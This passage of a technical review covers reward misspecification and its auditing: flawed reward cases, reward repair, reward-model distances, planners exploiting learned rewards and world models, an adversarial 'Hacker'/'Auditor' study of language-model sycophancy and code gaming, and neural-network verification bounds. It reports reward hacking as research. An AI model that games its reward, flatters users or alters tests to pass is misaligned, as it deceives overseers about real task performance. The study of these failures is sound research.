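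They also found that experts typically judged each state and action by how good it was in itself. Learning algorithms maximise the total reward, so individually sensible scores can still specify the wrong task.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cites Booth and colleagues' finding that practitioners struggle with a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty. The agent has to eat as often as possible, but food and water are in different corners and it can't eat while thirsty. A designer might give 1 for each step when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.6 when it is only hungry, and 0 when it is both. These scores rank the three conditions sensibly. An agent that stays by the water earns 0.6 per step. If an agent that walks back and forth spends 40 per cent of its steps neither hungry nor thirsty, 20 per cent only hungry and 40 per cent both, it earns 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52 per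 step, so the best plan is to stay by the water and never eat.

### Stronger agents can find what weaker ones miss

An auditor who doubts a reward function can train a small agent on it and watch what the agent does. In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested how far such results carry over to stronger agents. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four environments and trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. In some environments they also varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

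| Environment | Flawed rewards | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (a video game) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One traffic task rewarded average speed instead of short commutes, the same flaw that made cars block the on-ramp in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests. Smaller networks learned to merge onto the motorway and slowed the other cars slightly. Only networks above a certain size blocked the ramp. An auditor who had tested the reward with a small network would have seen normal merging, with nothing to suggest what a larger one would do. A clean test therefore clears a reward only for agents about as capable as the one tested. (Attack tests on graders depend on the attacker's strength in the same way.)

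More capable agents didn't always do worse. In Riverraid, one flawed reward function encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better and also scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on, so they earned a high reward for doing nothing.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Their detectors rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one between 45 and 89 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Each detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks. The test used only 10 to 23 policies per task, and one author labelled them all.

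The flaws were deliberate, so five failures out of nine is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewards fail. Later researchers have used these environments to test remedies.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

The remedy in *Inverse Reward Design* begins with the environment the designer had in mind. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward w̃ if it leads to good behaviour there. If w* is the true reward, then

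P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × the true return of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the design environment)

where β says how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability for each possible true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer forgot that lava exists. In a place without lava, the robot would behave the same whatever reward lava had, so the written reward gives no evidence about whether lava is good or bad. The robot therefore samples several possible true rewards and plans for the worst one at each step, which keeps it out of the lava.

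In simulations where lava covered 5 per cent of the new map, this robot entered lava less often than one that maximized the reward as written. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on familiar terrain, because such a classifier could easily label some of the lava as the target. The experiments involved no human designers. The method has to solve planning problems repeatedly, assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features, and makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones.

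An auditor could use the same reasoning to list the features that the design environment never tested, but it would not help with a loophole already present in that environment. In CoastRunners, the score leads the boat to circle in the lagoon in the design environment, so under this method the circling would count as evidence that the designer wants it.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents Preference-Based Reward Repair, a four-step iterative method that keeps the written reward and learns a correction g to add to it.

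1. Train an agent on the current reward, which at first is the written one.
2. Collect trajectories from this agent and from a reference policy, such as an older controller.
3. Ask which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. Fit g to all the answers so far.

Raising the better trajectory's return or lowering the worse one's can correct a misranked pair. The method favours lowering the worse one's, on the theory that most reward hacking comes from rewarding something too much. To do this, it adds two penalties to the usual measure of how well the reward fits the answers. One discourages changing either trajectory's return when the written reward already ranked the pair correctly, and the other discourages changing the better trajectory's return when the written reward misranked the pair. Both penalties shrink over time in case the theory is wrong.

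In the original boat game, for example, shuffling on one tile earns 50 and a slightly clumsy clockwise run earns 47. Under the usual model of such answers, a person prefers the clockwise run with probability 1 / (1 + e³), or about 5 per cent. If the correction subtracts 6 from the reward for shuffling and doesn't change the reward for the clockwise run, the probability rises to 95 per cent.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the tomato-watering game, with three random seeds each. They compared it with methods that learn a reward from scratch, correct the hand-written reward differently, or keep the agent close to the reference policy. After two corrections, the method outperformed all of them except in traffic, where it tied with learning from scratch. By the end it matched or beat every alternative in all four environments and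 also outperformed the reference policies. It still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random.

The answers came from the true reward with added noise, not from people. When the researchers trained longer on the repaired insulin reward, true performance eventually got worse. So a repair, like a clean test result, may hold only for the amount of training used to check it.

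The insulin task also shows that whether a reward is judged flawed depends on whose aims count. Pan and colleagues treated the patient's costs as the true reward and health risk as the flawed one, and they faulted the larger networks for giving more insulin. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reversed these roles, treating health risk as the true reward.

They also prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free answers about every pair of trajectories the two policies can produce. The result rules out an inversion only between those two policies, so other policies could still exploit the repaired reward.

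### Distances between reward functions

Comparing two formulas term by term can mislead, because potential-based shaping can make equivalent rewards look very different. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a distance that avoids this. It first converts each reward to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

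√((1 − ρ) / 2)

Two rewards that differ only in shaping and positive scale have a distance of 0, and exact opposites have a distance of 1. A correlation of 0.8 gives a distance of about 0.32.

The EPIC distance depends on the chosen transitions, and its standard form also uses rewards for transitions that may be physically impossible. DARD, a successor, uses a model of the environment to concentrate on plausible transitions. In STARC, another family of distances, a small distance guarantees a limit on how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward.

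All of these distances require a second reward that the auditor trusts, and a designer who had one could train on it instead. Knox and colleagues make the same point about learned rewards, which they see no way to evaluate without already knowing the true reward. The distances are therefore most useful in research, where the true reward is known, or for checking how much a new draft differs from an old one. A positive correlation with the true reward also doesn't rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues found that the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases they checked, including cases with reward hacking.

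The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a reward's returns agree with a person's ranking of some trajectories, rather than with a trusted reward. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 11 practitioners chose between finished rewards using different kinds of help, including the coefficient. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) argues that choosing between finished rewards is too simple a test to establish the coefficient's practical value, and had 11 practitioners tune a reward's weights from scratch. The coefficient is quick enough to use during tuning because it doesn't require training an agent.

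It can still miss a plan that nobody thought to include. A reviewer of the original cleaning reward might rank three plans: vacuum and dock, dock immediately, and do nothing. Their returns of 13, 10 and 0 match that ranking, so the reward gets a perfect score even though dumping and vacuuming in a loop earns 22. The shaping check does better here, because a reviewer can object to giving 3 for each act of vacuuming, when the designer wants a clean floor, without having thought of the loop. Someone still has to calculate the loop's return to find out whether it earns more than the intended plan.

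## Planners that search against learned reward models

A reviewer can read a written rule that gives a reward of 3 for each act of vacuuming and object to it, but can't find such a rule by reading a neural network that supplies the reward. Suppose people compare recordings of the cleaning robot, none of which show it emptying its bag. A network that rewards every act of vacuuming and one that rewards a clean floor would fit those comparisons equally well. A planner that optimises the first network would choose to dump dirt and vacuum it up repeatedly, a behaviour nobody has rated.

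Search also magnifies ordinary errors on familiar plans. Suppose 100 plans all have a true return of 10, and the reward model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring plan will have a predicted return of about 12.5, and the extra 2.5 is all error. Because a planner chooses plans by their scores, it tends to choose plans that the model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly notes that a reward model can predict well on data like its training data and still be unreliable on the outputs that optimisation selects.

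### Asking people about imagined behaviour

One remedy is to run the search before deployment and ask people about the results. In 2019, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* presented ReQueST, a method that does this in four steps.

1. Train a model of the environment on recorded behaviour, so that it can predict where a sequence of actions leads.
2. Use that model to construct imaginary behaviour. Some of it maximises the predicted reward. The rest minimises the reward, maximises the disagreement between several reward models, or differs as much as possible from earlier examples.
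3. Ask a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain the reward models on the labels, and repeat until the person is satisfied.

Searching for examples that maximise the learned reward can reveal unintended high-reward plans without any agent having to carry them out. This matters if the first real execution of a bad plan could do serious harm.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. The first demonstrations showed neutral states near the starting corner and a few good ones further up and to the right. The reward model extrapolated that states even further in that direction, past the goal, were also good, so the first reward-maximising examples lay in the far corner. After the user labelled them neutral, later examples clustered inside the goal.

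The researchers measured the false-positive rate, the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward model classified as good. With ReQueST, this rate fell until such mistakes were rare. The comparison methods collected feedback only on behaviour that an agent had carried out, and their reward models continued to rate the area past the goal as good. ReQueST's model also identified every unsafe state and its agent never entered the trap, whereas the other methods' models identified none and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

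The test favoured ReQueST because the researchers deliberately started the deployed agent in the far corner, near a trap that the other methods had almost no chance to visit. When the agent started where it had trained, ReQueST did no better than the other methods. The "user" was a program that knew the true reward. The researchers also measured the false-positive rate on a fixed set of expert and random trajectories, which may not include the states a planner would choose next. Leaving out only the reward-maximising examples did not make the navigation model less accurate, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much those examples contributed.

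Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested the same idea with human contractors. Their agent had to eat three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to collect data for the environment model, and 10 hours drawing curves to rate each moment of a clip. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the next 200 came from plans that maximised or minimised the predicted reward. The agent ate two apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning.

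Rahtz and colleagues also found a loophole by thinking about the instructions they gave contractors. The contractors rewarded the agent for being close to an apple, so the best plan was to walk up to one and stay there. To prevent this, they added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward dropped from at least 0.7 to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it does when the agent eats an apple. An auditor would want to check whether the agent can trigger the same drop by turning away from the apple.

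People can only label behaviour they understand, which limits this kind of search. In a car-racing game, ReQueST's examples were incomprehensible unless they closely followed the environment model. This restriction also prevents the search from finding strange behaviour that the environment model can't produce.

### How harder search affects the true return

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured what happens when a planner optimises a learned reward without this correction. Their robots start with a cloned policy, a network that imitates recorded behaviour. At every step, a planner called MPPI tries to improve on it.

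1. It takes the cloned policy's next 20 actions and makes 256 noisy copies of them, called proposals.
2. It simulates each proposal and adds up the learned rewards to get a score, Ĵ.
3. It averages the proposals, weighting each in proportion to exp(Ĵ/λ), and carries out the first action of the average.

The temperature λ controls how strongly the planner favors high-scoring proposals. At λ = 3 the preference is weak, and at λ = 0.01 almost all the weight goes to the highest-scoring proposals. The planner used the true simulator, so errors in predicting outcomes could not have caused the failures.

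The reward models were small networks trained on comparisons between pairs of clips. Crowd workers compared 2,000 pairs for two simulated walkers, a cheetah and a hopper. They agreed with the true ranking on 73 per cent of the cheetah pairs and 64 per cent of the hopper pairs. For a robot arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate, a noisy program supplied labels that were right 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Bakshi and Bose also labelled some of the arm's clips themselves, without knowing which clip had the higher return. The table shows the average true return.

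| Planner | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Gentle search, learned reward | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search, learned reward | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |

With the learned reward, hard search did worse than the cloned policy in every column. The largest drop was 76 per cent, from 898 to 216. In that setting, hard search failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy had opened it in all 10 of its runs. The reward models' held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons set aside from training that they predicted correctly, ranged from 0.75 to 0.97, and was highest in the setting where hard search never opened the drawer.

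The hopper result is harder to interpret because intensive search also hurt performance when the planner had the true reward. The planner looks only 20 steps ahead, and the hopper can fall over after that.

The labeller couldn't tell which clip was better in 55 of the 300 pairs. On the other 245, the labels agreed with the true ranking 97.6 per cent of the time. When Bakshi and Bose retrained the model on all 300 pairs, labelled by the true ranking, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Removing 55 random pairs gave the same result. When they instead removed the 55 pairs the labeller couldn't judge, hard search never opened the drawer, even though every remaining label was correct.

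More labels helped in some tasks. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search improved the drawer result from 899 to 948, but still reduced the plate result from 977 to 319. In a third arm task, opening a window, search helped regardless of the number of labels.

The arm failed at the drawer task in two ways. With synthetic labels, the planner found an unintended high-reward plan. The arm moved to a part of the workspace that the recordings never covered, and the reward model's score for the episode rose as the true return fell. With human labels, the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle, and the episode's score fell along with its true return. Bakshi and Bose think the planner kept choosing plans that looked good and then replacing them at the next step. An auditor who searches only for complete trajectories with high scores could miss this second failure, since its trajectory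 doesn't score well.

### Why held-out accuracy gives no warning

Held-out comparisons come from the same recordings as the training data. For the arm, those recordings range from clean demonstrations to very noisy ones, so many pairs should be easy to rank. The planner, however, has to rank 256 variations on a single plan, sometimes in states that no recording reached.

Bakshi and Bose tested this directly on the planner's own proposals. The drawer model trained on 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the proposals' true returns. If both are roughly Gaussian, the model ranks two proposals correctly about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The hopper model showed the opposite pattern, as its step-by-step correlation with the true reward was 0.08 on the labelled data, but its correlation on the proposals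 was 0.66.

Work on other systems also suggests that the usual scores for reward models are a poor guide to how the models perform in use. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much they improved a language model in training. Models with higher accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, tended to produce less improvement, and accuracy on examples from the training set was a better predictor. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models that differed markedly in how well they fitted people's preferences led to similar policies across 12 control tasks. *Position* (2026) reports that three reward models for robots agreed with people on only 52 to 62 per cent of comparisons in tool-use tasks, yet predicted high rewards.

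### A bound on what the search can lose

Bakshi and Bose also derive a limit on how far the true gain from a search can fall short of the apparent gain. Let Jᵢ be the true return of proposal i, Ĵᵢ its score, and eᵢ = Ĵᵢ − Jᵢ the error. The planner gives proposal i a weight wᵢ, scaled so that the weights average 1. Without search, every weight is 1. If the planner picks one of N proposals, that one has weight N and the others have weight 0.

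The apparent gain from searching is the average of (wᵢ − 1)Ĵᵢ, and the true gain is the average of (wᵢ − 1)Jᵢ. Subtracting gives

apparent gain − true gain = average of (wᵢ − 1)eᵢ

An error shared by all the proposals makes no difference, because the values of wᵢ − 1 average zero. We can therefore measure each error from the mean error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the sizes of its two factors, so

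|apparent gain − true gain| ≤ σₑ · s

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors across the proposals and s = √(average of (wᵢ − 1)²) is the distance that the planner has moved from treating them all equally. This distance is the √χ² in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, applied here to the proposals at one state. The two sides are equal when the errors are proportional to wᵢ − 1, so no smaller bound holds for every error with the same spread.

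A planner that divides its weight equally among the best k of N proposals has s = √(N/k − 1). For the single best of 256, this is √255, or about 16. If the scores are Gaussian, the best one is about √(2 ln 256) ≈ 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. Writing σ for the standard deviation of the scores, the planner can guarantee a true gain of only

3.3σ − 16σₑ

This is positive only if the error spread σₑ is less than about 0.21 times the score spread σ. (3.3 is an approximation for large N. The true average for 256 proposals is nearer 2.8, which lowers the limit to about 0.18.) To meet either limit, the scores need a correlation of about 0.98 with the true returns across the proposals, and the drawer model's correlation was 0.07.

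The bound is very pessimistic, because its worst case puts almost all the error on the one proposal the planner picks. If instead the errors are also Gaussian and the correlation is 0.5, picking the best of 256 brings an average true gain of about 0.7σ, while the bound allows a loss of about 11σ. Hard search still lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of true return at its worst state, depending on the setting. The planner replans at each of the 150 to 200 steps in an episode, so it has many chances to reach a state like that.

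A planner can guarantee more by spreading its weight. If it gives equal weight to the best 128 of the 256 proposals, s is 1 and the apparent gain is about 0.8σ, so it can tolerate an error spread of up to 0.8σ. Bakshi and Bose prove that the best guarantee comes from weights of the form

wᵢ = max(0, (Ĵᵢ − c)/λ), with λ chosen so that λ · s = σₑ

where c keeps the average weight at 1. If the error spread is at least as large as the score spread, no weighting guarantees a gain and the planner should not search at all. When Bakshi and Bose gave this rule the true error spread, it lost at none of the 2,042 states they tested. Drawing more samples makes hard search less safe, since the possible loss grows with √N and the apparent gain only with √(log N).

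### Calibration from 100 ranked pairs

In practice nobody knows σₑ. One common estimate is the disagreement between several reward models, but models trained on the same labels share many mistakes, and this estimate was too low by a factor of up to 2.8. Bakshi and Bose instead rank 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and count the share c that the reward model puts in the same order. For Gaussian returns, the correlation is

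ρ = sin(π(c − ½))

and the error spread is σ√(1 − ρ²). If the model orders 75 pairs correctly, ρ is 0.71 and the error spread is 0.71σ. If it orders 50 or fewer correctly, the planner doesn't search.

When the true returns supplied the rankings, the calibrated planner succeeded in every run on the drawer and the plate, and kept 86 to 94 per cent of the cloned policy's return. Hard search with the same reward models succeeded in 8 of 10 runs on the drawer and 6 of 10 on the plate. With the reward model trained on human labels, the calibration always turned search off. Calibration therefore prevented damage on the drawer and the plate but did not improve on the cloned policy. The calibrated planner did better than the cloned policy on the hopper (539 against 502) and worse on the cheetah (357 against 412). On the window task, its conservative setting lost some of the benefit of searching.

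A deployed robot needs a person to rank the pairs. If that person also labelled the reward model's training data, their rankings will agree with any labelling mistakes the model has learned from them, and so won't reveal those mistakes. When one author ranked pairs for a reward model trained on his own labels, the planner relied too heavily on the model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it barely searched and opened the drawer every time.

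Ties made this worse. Both authors called about 70 per cent of the pairs ties, which left only the easy pairs and inflated the agreement. Correcting for the ties brought the first author's result back to 10 out of 10, but such a correction can't reveal a bias that the labeller and the model share.

Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 synthetic labels on episodes that the planner had produced, which raised the drawer result under hard search from 504 to 834. When they also scored each plan by the mean of five reward models' scores minus the standard deviation, the result rose to 975, above the cloned policy's 898. These results support ReQueST's use of reward-maximising examples more strongly than ReQueST's own experiments did.

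### Planners that exploit a learned model of the environment

A planner that predicts outcomes with a learned model can exploit errors in that model, so it can fail even when the reward is right. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often this happens in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. Their planners search for actions whose predicted result looks most like a picture of the goal. The cost is the distance between the two, so a low predicted cost is equivalent to a high reward. The cross-entropy method, one of these planners, samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around those, and repeats this 30 times.

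In a task where an agent has to go through a door in a wall, the plan after 11 rounds solved 56 per cent of the problems. The success rate dropped to 39 per cent after 30 rounds and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

Tian and colleagues turn this into a test. They run the planner once on each problem and execute its current plan in a simulator after every round. The planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems that it solved in some round but failed with its final plan. For the cross-entropy method on the wall task, the final plan failed 64 of the 122 problems that an earlier plan had solved, a rate of 52 per cent. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the rate ranged from 0 to 68 per cent. Seven combinations had rates of 14 per cent or more, and the other six had at most 8 per cent. (The rate leaves out problems that the planner never solved,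 so a low rate doesn't mean that the planner is good.)

Tian and colleagues could compare a failing plan's predicted cost with that of an earlier working plan in 61 wall problems and 21 problems where an arm moves a cube. In all 82, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. They also tried several scores meant to flag unusual predictions. Given a failing plan and a working one, these scores ranked the failing plan as more suspicious between 46 and 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The planner had already selected plans whose predicted endings looked realistic.

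The wall failures came from a mismatch in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both, and its validation error looked normal. Retraining on corrected positions lowered the adversarial rate from 52 to 5 per cent.

The paper also offers a repair that needs no corrected data. A small second network estimates from the predicted states which actions would have produced them, and the planning objective penalizes planned actions that don't match. This round-trip check raised success on the wall task from 39 to 76 per cent. It did not significantly help planners with a low adversarial rate, and in one case success fell from 67 to 52 per cent.

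An auditor could run the same kind of test on a reward model by saving the best plan at several points in a search and asking a person to judge each one. If the early plans are good and the later ones are bad, optimising further against that reward model is unsafe. Tian and colleagues expect learned rewards to show the same pattern but didn't test them.

### Training a language model to find exploits

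When a reward model scores text, the plan is a written answer, and another language model can do the searching. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* trains two networks against a fixed reward model. The first, called the Hacker, is a language model that earns

reward-model score + 0.5 × log(Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)

minus a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary text. The second, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates whether an answer is genuine or an exploit. Its genuine examples are answers that people preferred. Its exploits are Hacker answers that score higher than the preferred answer but whose activations differ from the rejected answer's in another direction than the preferred answer's do.

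The Auditor then helps train a new model. Training multiplies each reward by a power of the Auditor's probability, so an answer that looks like an exploit gets almost no reward. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means hard-coding outputs or altering tests.

| Measure (lower is better) | Before reinforcement learning | Reward model alone | Reward model retrained on Hacker answers | Auditor adjusts rewards |
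|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers removed part of the problem, which suggests that the Hacker found exploits the model had missed. Adjusting rewards with the Auditor removed more of it, but code gaming was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

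The paper's counts show how poorly a reward model can distinguish genuine answers from exploits at the top of its range. Among the answers it analysed that scored above 0.85, 32 were genuine and 74 were exploits for sycophancy, while 2 were genuine and 303 were exploits for code gaming. In a separate balanced set of 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all scoring above 0.85, the genuine answers had an average score of 0.91 and the exploits 0.89. The Auditor gave the genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21.

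Other figures are less impressive. Averaged over the three tasks, the Auditor rated a random genuine answer above a random exploit 82 per cent of the time. The figure for code gaming was 84 per cent, but the paper also reports error rates of 5.6 and 5.2 per cent on that task. Error rates that low would require a figure of at least 89 per cent, so the two results can't describe the same set of answers. The Auditor may also partly have learned to recognise the source of an answer rather than exploits, because all the genuine examples in training come from the preference data and all the exploits from the Hacker.

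An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit may not recognise another. For transfers between sycophancy and excessive length, the figure was still 75 to 77 per cent, but for transfers to or from code gaming it was 55 to 62 per cent, not far above guessing. Evaluators looking for an unknown exploit therefore can't rely on a detector trained on familiar ones. The method also needs access to the reward model's activations, which outside evaluators often lack.

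### One planner's result may not hold for another

A clean result may hold only for the optimiser that produced it, as with the small networks that Pan and colleagues trained. Bakshi and Bose also tried a version of the cross-entropy method that favours plans on which the reward models disagree. It was the strongest planner they tested with the true reward, but with the learned reward it scored 68 on the plate task and never succeeded. Hard MPPI search with the learned reward scored 436 and succeeded in 15 of 20 runs.

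Their theorem doesn't remove this dependence, because it covers only the choice among the 256 proposals at one state and doesn't cover plans that the planner never sampled. The calibration covers even less, because it averages over many states and the reward model may be worse at some of them. To certify a reward model for every planner, an auditor would need an upper bound on the model's score over all the unwanted plans an agent could carry out.

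## Where upper bounds become too loose to inform

Engineers already compute valid upper bounds on the outputs of neural networks, including ones that steer aircraft and vehicles, but these bounds are often too high to separate unwanted plans from intended ones. The delete relaxation raised false alarms because its agent never used anything up. With neural networks, long episodes and agents that write code, bounds become uninformative for other reasons, some of which would remain even if every calculation were exact.

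### Bounding a single network

Many verification tools work on networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

Suppose a tiny reward model with two such units scores a state x as

r(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

and x can be anything from −1 to 3. The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, so the true maximum is 1.

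The quickest method bounds each unit separately. The first unit outputs at most 3 and the second at least 0, which gives an upper bound of 3 on the reward. No state reaches this bound, because the first unit outputs 3 only when x is 3, and the second unit then outputs 2.

A linear relaxation gives a tighter bound because it keeps track of x. It replaces the bent graph of each unit with the smallest triangle that contains it. At x = 1, the triangle lets the first unit output up to 1.5 instead of 1, while the second can still output 0, so the bound is 1.5.

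An exact answer requires treating positive and negative x as separate cases for the first unit. A mixed-integer program does this with a yes-or-no variable for each unit whose input could have either sign. Fifty such units can give 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵.

A tighter relaxation would avoid those combinations, but Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) explain in *Polyhedral Enclosures* that the tightest linear description of a unit with several inputs needs a number of constraints that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. When they added only the first 100 constraints for each problem, the running time fell from 520 to 305 seconds on one problem but rose from 1,949 to 2,285 seconds on another, compared with their standard method.

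A tool that relaxes each unit separately leaves slack in its bounds even if it describes each unit perfectly, as the two-unit example shows. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) call this limit a barrier in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They computed the best relaxation of this type for image classifiers, but it did little to close the gap between the bounds and the errors that attacks found.

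The method in Zhang and Xu's *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) lets the user choose how much slack to accept. It ranks the uncertain units by the area of their triangles and relaxes enough of them to keep the number of yes-or-no variables within a fixed limit. Area is only a rough guide to which units should be treated exactly. In the example, the second unit has the larger triangle (2 against 1.5), but treating it exactly leaves the bound at 1.5, while treating the first unit exactly lowers the bound to 1.

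### Errors that compound from step to step

A plan takes many steps, and the usual way to follow a network through them is set propagation.

1. Start with a box that contains every possible starting state.
2. Bound the actions that the network could choose anywhere in that box.
3. Bound the states that those actions could lead to, and draw a new box around them.
4. Repeat from the new box.

An auditor could use this to bound the return by treating the reward collected so far as another state variable. The top of that variable's range after the final time step is an upper bound on the return. Before training, there is no finished network to analyse, so the second step of the analysis has to allow every action, which makes the boxes larger.

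Each new box also contains states that the system can't reach, and the next step treats them as reachable. This is called the wrapping effect. Suppose the states form a square with an area of 1, and each time step rotates the square by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has an area of 2. The next step rotates that whole box, and the new box around it has an area of 4. After eight steps, the real square is back where it started, but the box has an area of 256.

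*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) measures the effect on a simulated rover. A small neural network steers the rover past a round obstacle, using position estimates that can be wrong by half a metre in each direction. The aim is to find the starting states from which the rover could hit the obstacle within a given time. The table compares the results from NNV 2.0, a popular set-propagation tool, with those from the paper's own method, which doesn't propagate sets. The volumes combine position and heading.

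| Time allowed (seconds) | NNV 2.0 | Lin and colleagues' method | NNV's set is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 27 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 95 | 40 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 162 | 58 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 261 | 83 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 365 | 115 | 3.2 |

The ratio almost stops growing at the end, but the absolute excess still rises from 178 to 250. Both methods overestimate the danger because they rely on bounds for the steering network, so NNV's sets are probably further from the truth than the ratios show. A more careful setting of NNV lowered the ratio at one second from 2.4 to 2.0, but was impractical for longer times. The rover travels 2.5 metres in the longest test, so these figures cover only very short plans.

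A huge set can still be useful. Akinwande and colleagues compared their tool with CORA, a leading set-propagation program, on a car that has to keep a safe distance from another. CORA's final set was about 50 million times larger than theirs, but CORA still proved the car safe because most of the excess was in variables that the safety rule doesn't use. On a moving cart where the rule involves every variable, CORA's set was about 900 times larger and the proof failed. In a reward audit, only the slack in the running total matters in the end, but slack in other variables can spread to it whenever the reward depends on them.

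### Tighter methods and their costs

One remedy is to analyse several steps together. The tool writes the equations for k steps into a single program and draws a box only after the last step. With the rotating square, two steps together make a 90-degree turn, so the box fits exactly and no slack accumulates.

This method requires a much larger program. Akinwande and colleagues used it on a model car with four state variables and a controller with 500 hidden units. Their tool took 66 minutes to cover 50 time steps in five blocks of ten, while OVERTVerify, an older tool that gives tighter sets, took four and a half hours. On an aircraft model with six state variables, OVERTVerify exceeded three hours with only three steps per block. The newer tool could handle 20 steps within that time, but its sets were several orders of magnitude looser than OVERTVerify's.

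Running time depends on how a network is trained as well as on its size. When Akinwande and colleagues retrained the cart's controller with the same architecture, the analysis took 2 seconds instead of 562. A designer can therefore make a network much faster to verify by changing how it is trained.

Lin and colleagues use another remedy, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which doesn't use boxes. Their program covers the state space with a fixed grid and works backwards from the final moment, when each grid point's value is its distance from the obstacle. At each earlier moment, the value is the smaller of the current distance and the worst value the rover could have a moment later. A value of zero or less means the rover could crash from there. An auditor would store the highest obtainable return instead of a distance, much as the dual linear program assigns a value to each state of the cleaning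 robot.

For a controller simple enough to check exhaustively, this method also found a witness, the exact sequence of misperceptions that leads to a crash. By contrast, 10,000 random simulations from each grid point missed many of the dangerous states.

The method needs a lot of computation because it uses a grid. With 100 points for each variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, describe the same trade-off across the field: grid methods give strong guarantees but need too much computation in high dimensions, while set propagation scales better but loses precision. Their strategy combines forward analysis from the starting states with backward analysis from the goal and the unsafe states.

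All of this work concerns systems with a handful of variables and networks with hundreds of units, whereas a language model has billions of parameters and can receive any text as input.

### Errors in the model grow with the horizon

Even a tight bound is only as reliable as the model it is based on. Lin and colleagues also checked a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway, using a camera to estimate its position and heading. They proved the controller safe when estimation errors stayed within limits that covered 99.68 per cent of the errors on a set of simulated images. When they widened the limits to cover 99.7 per cent, it was unsafe.

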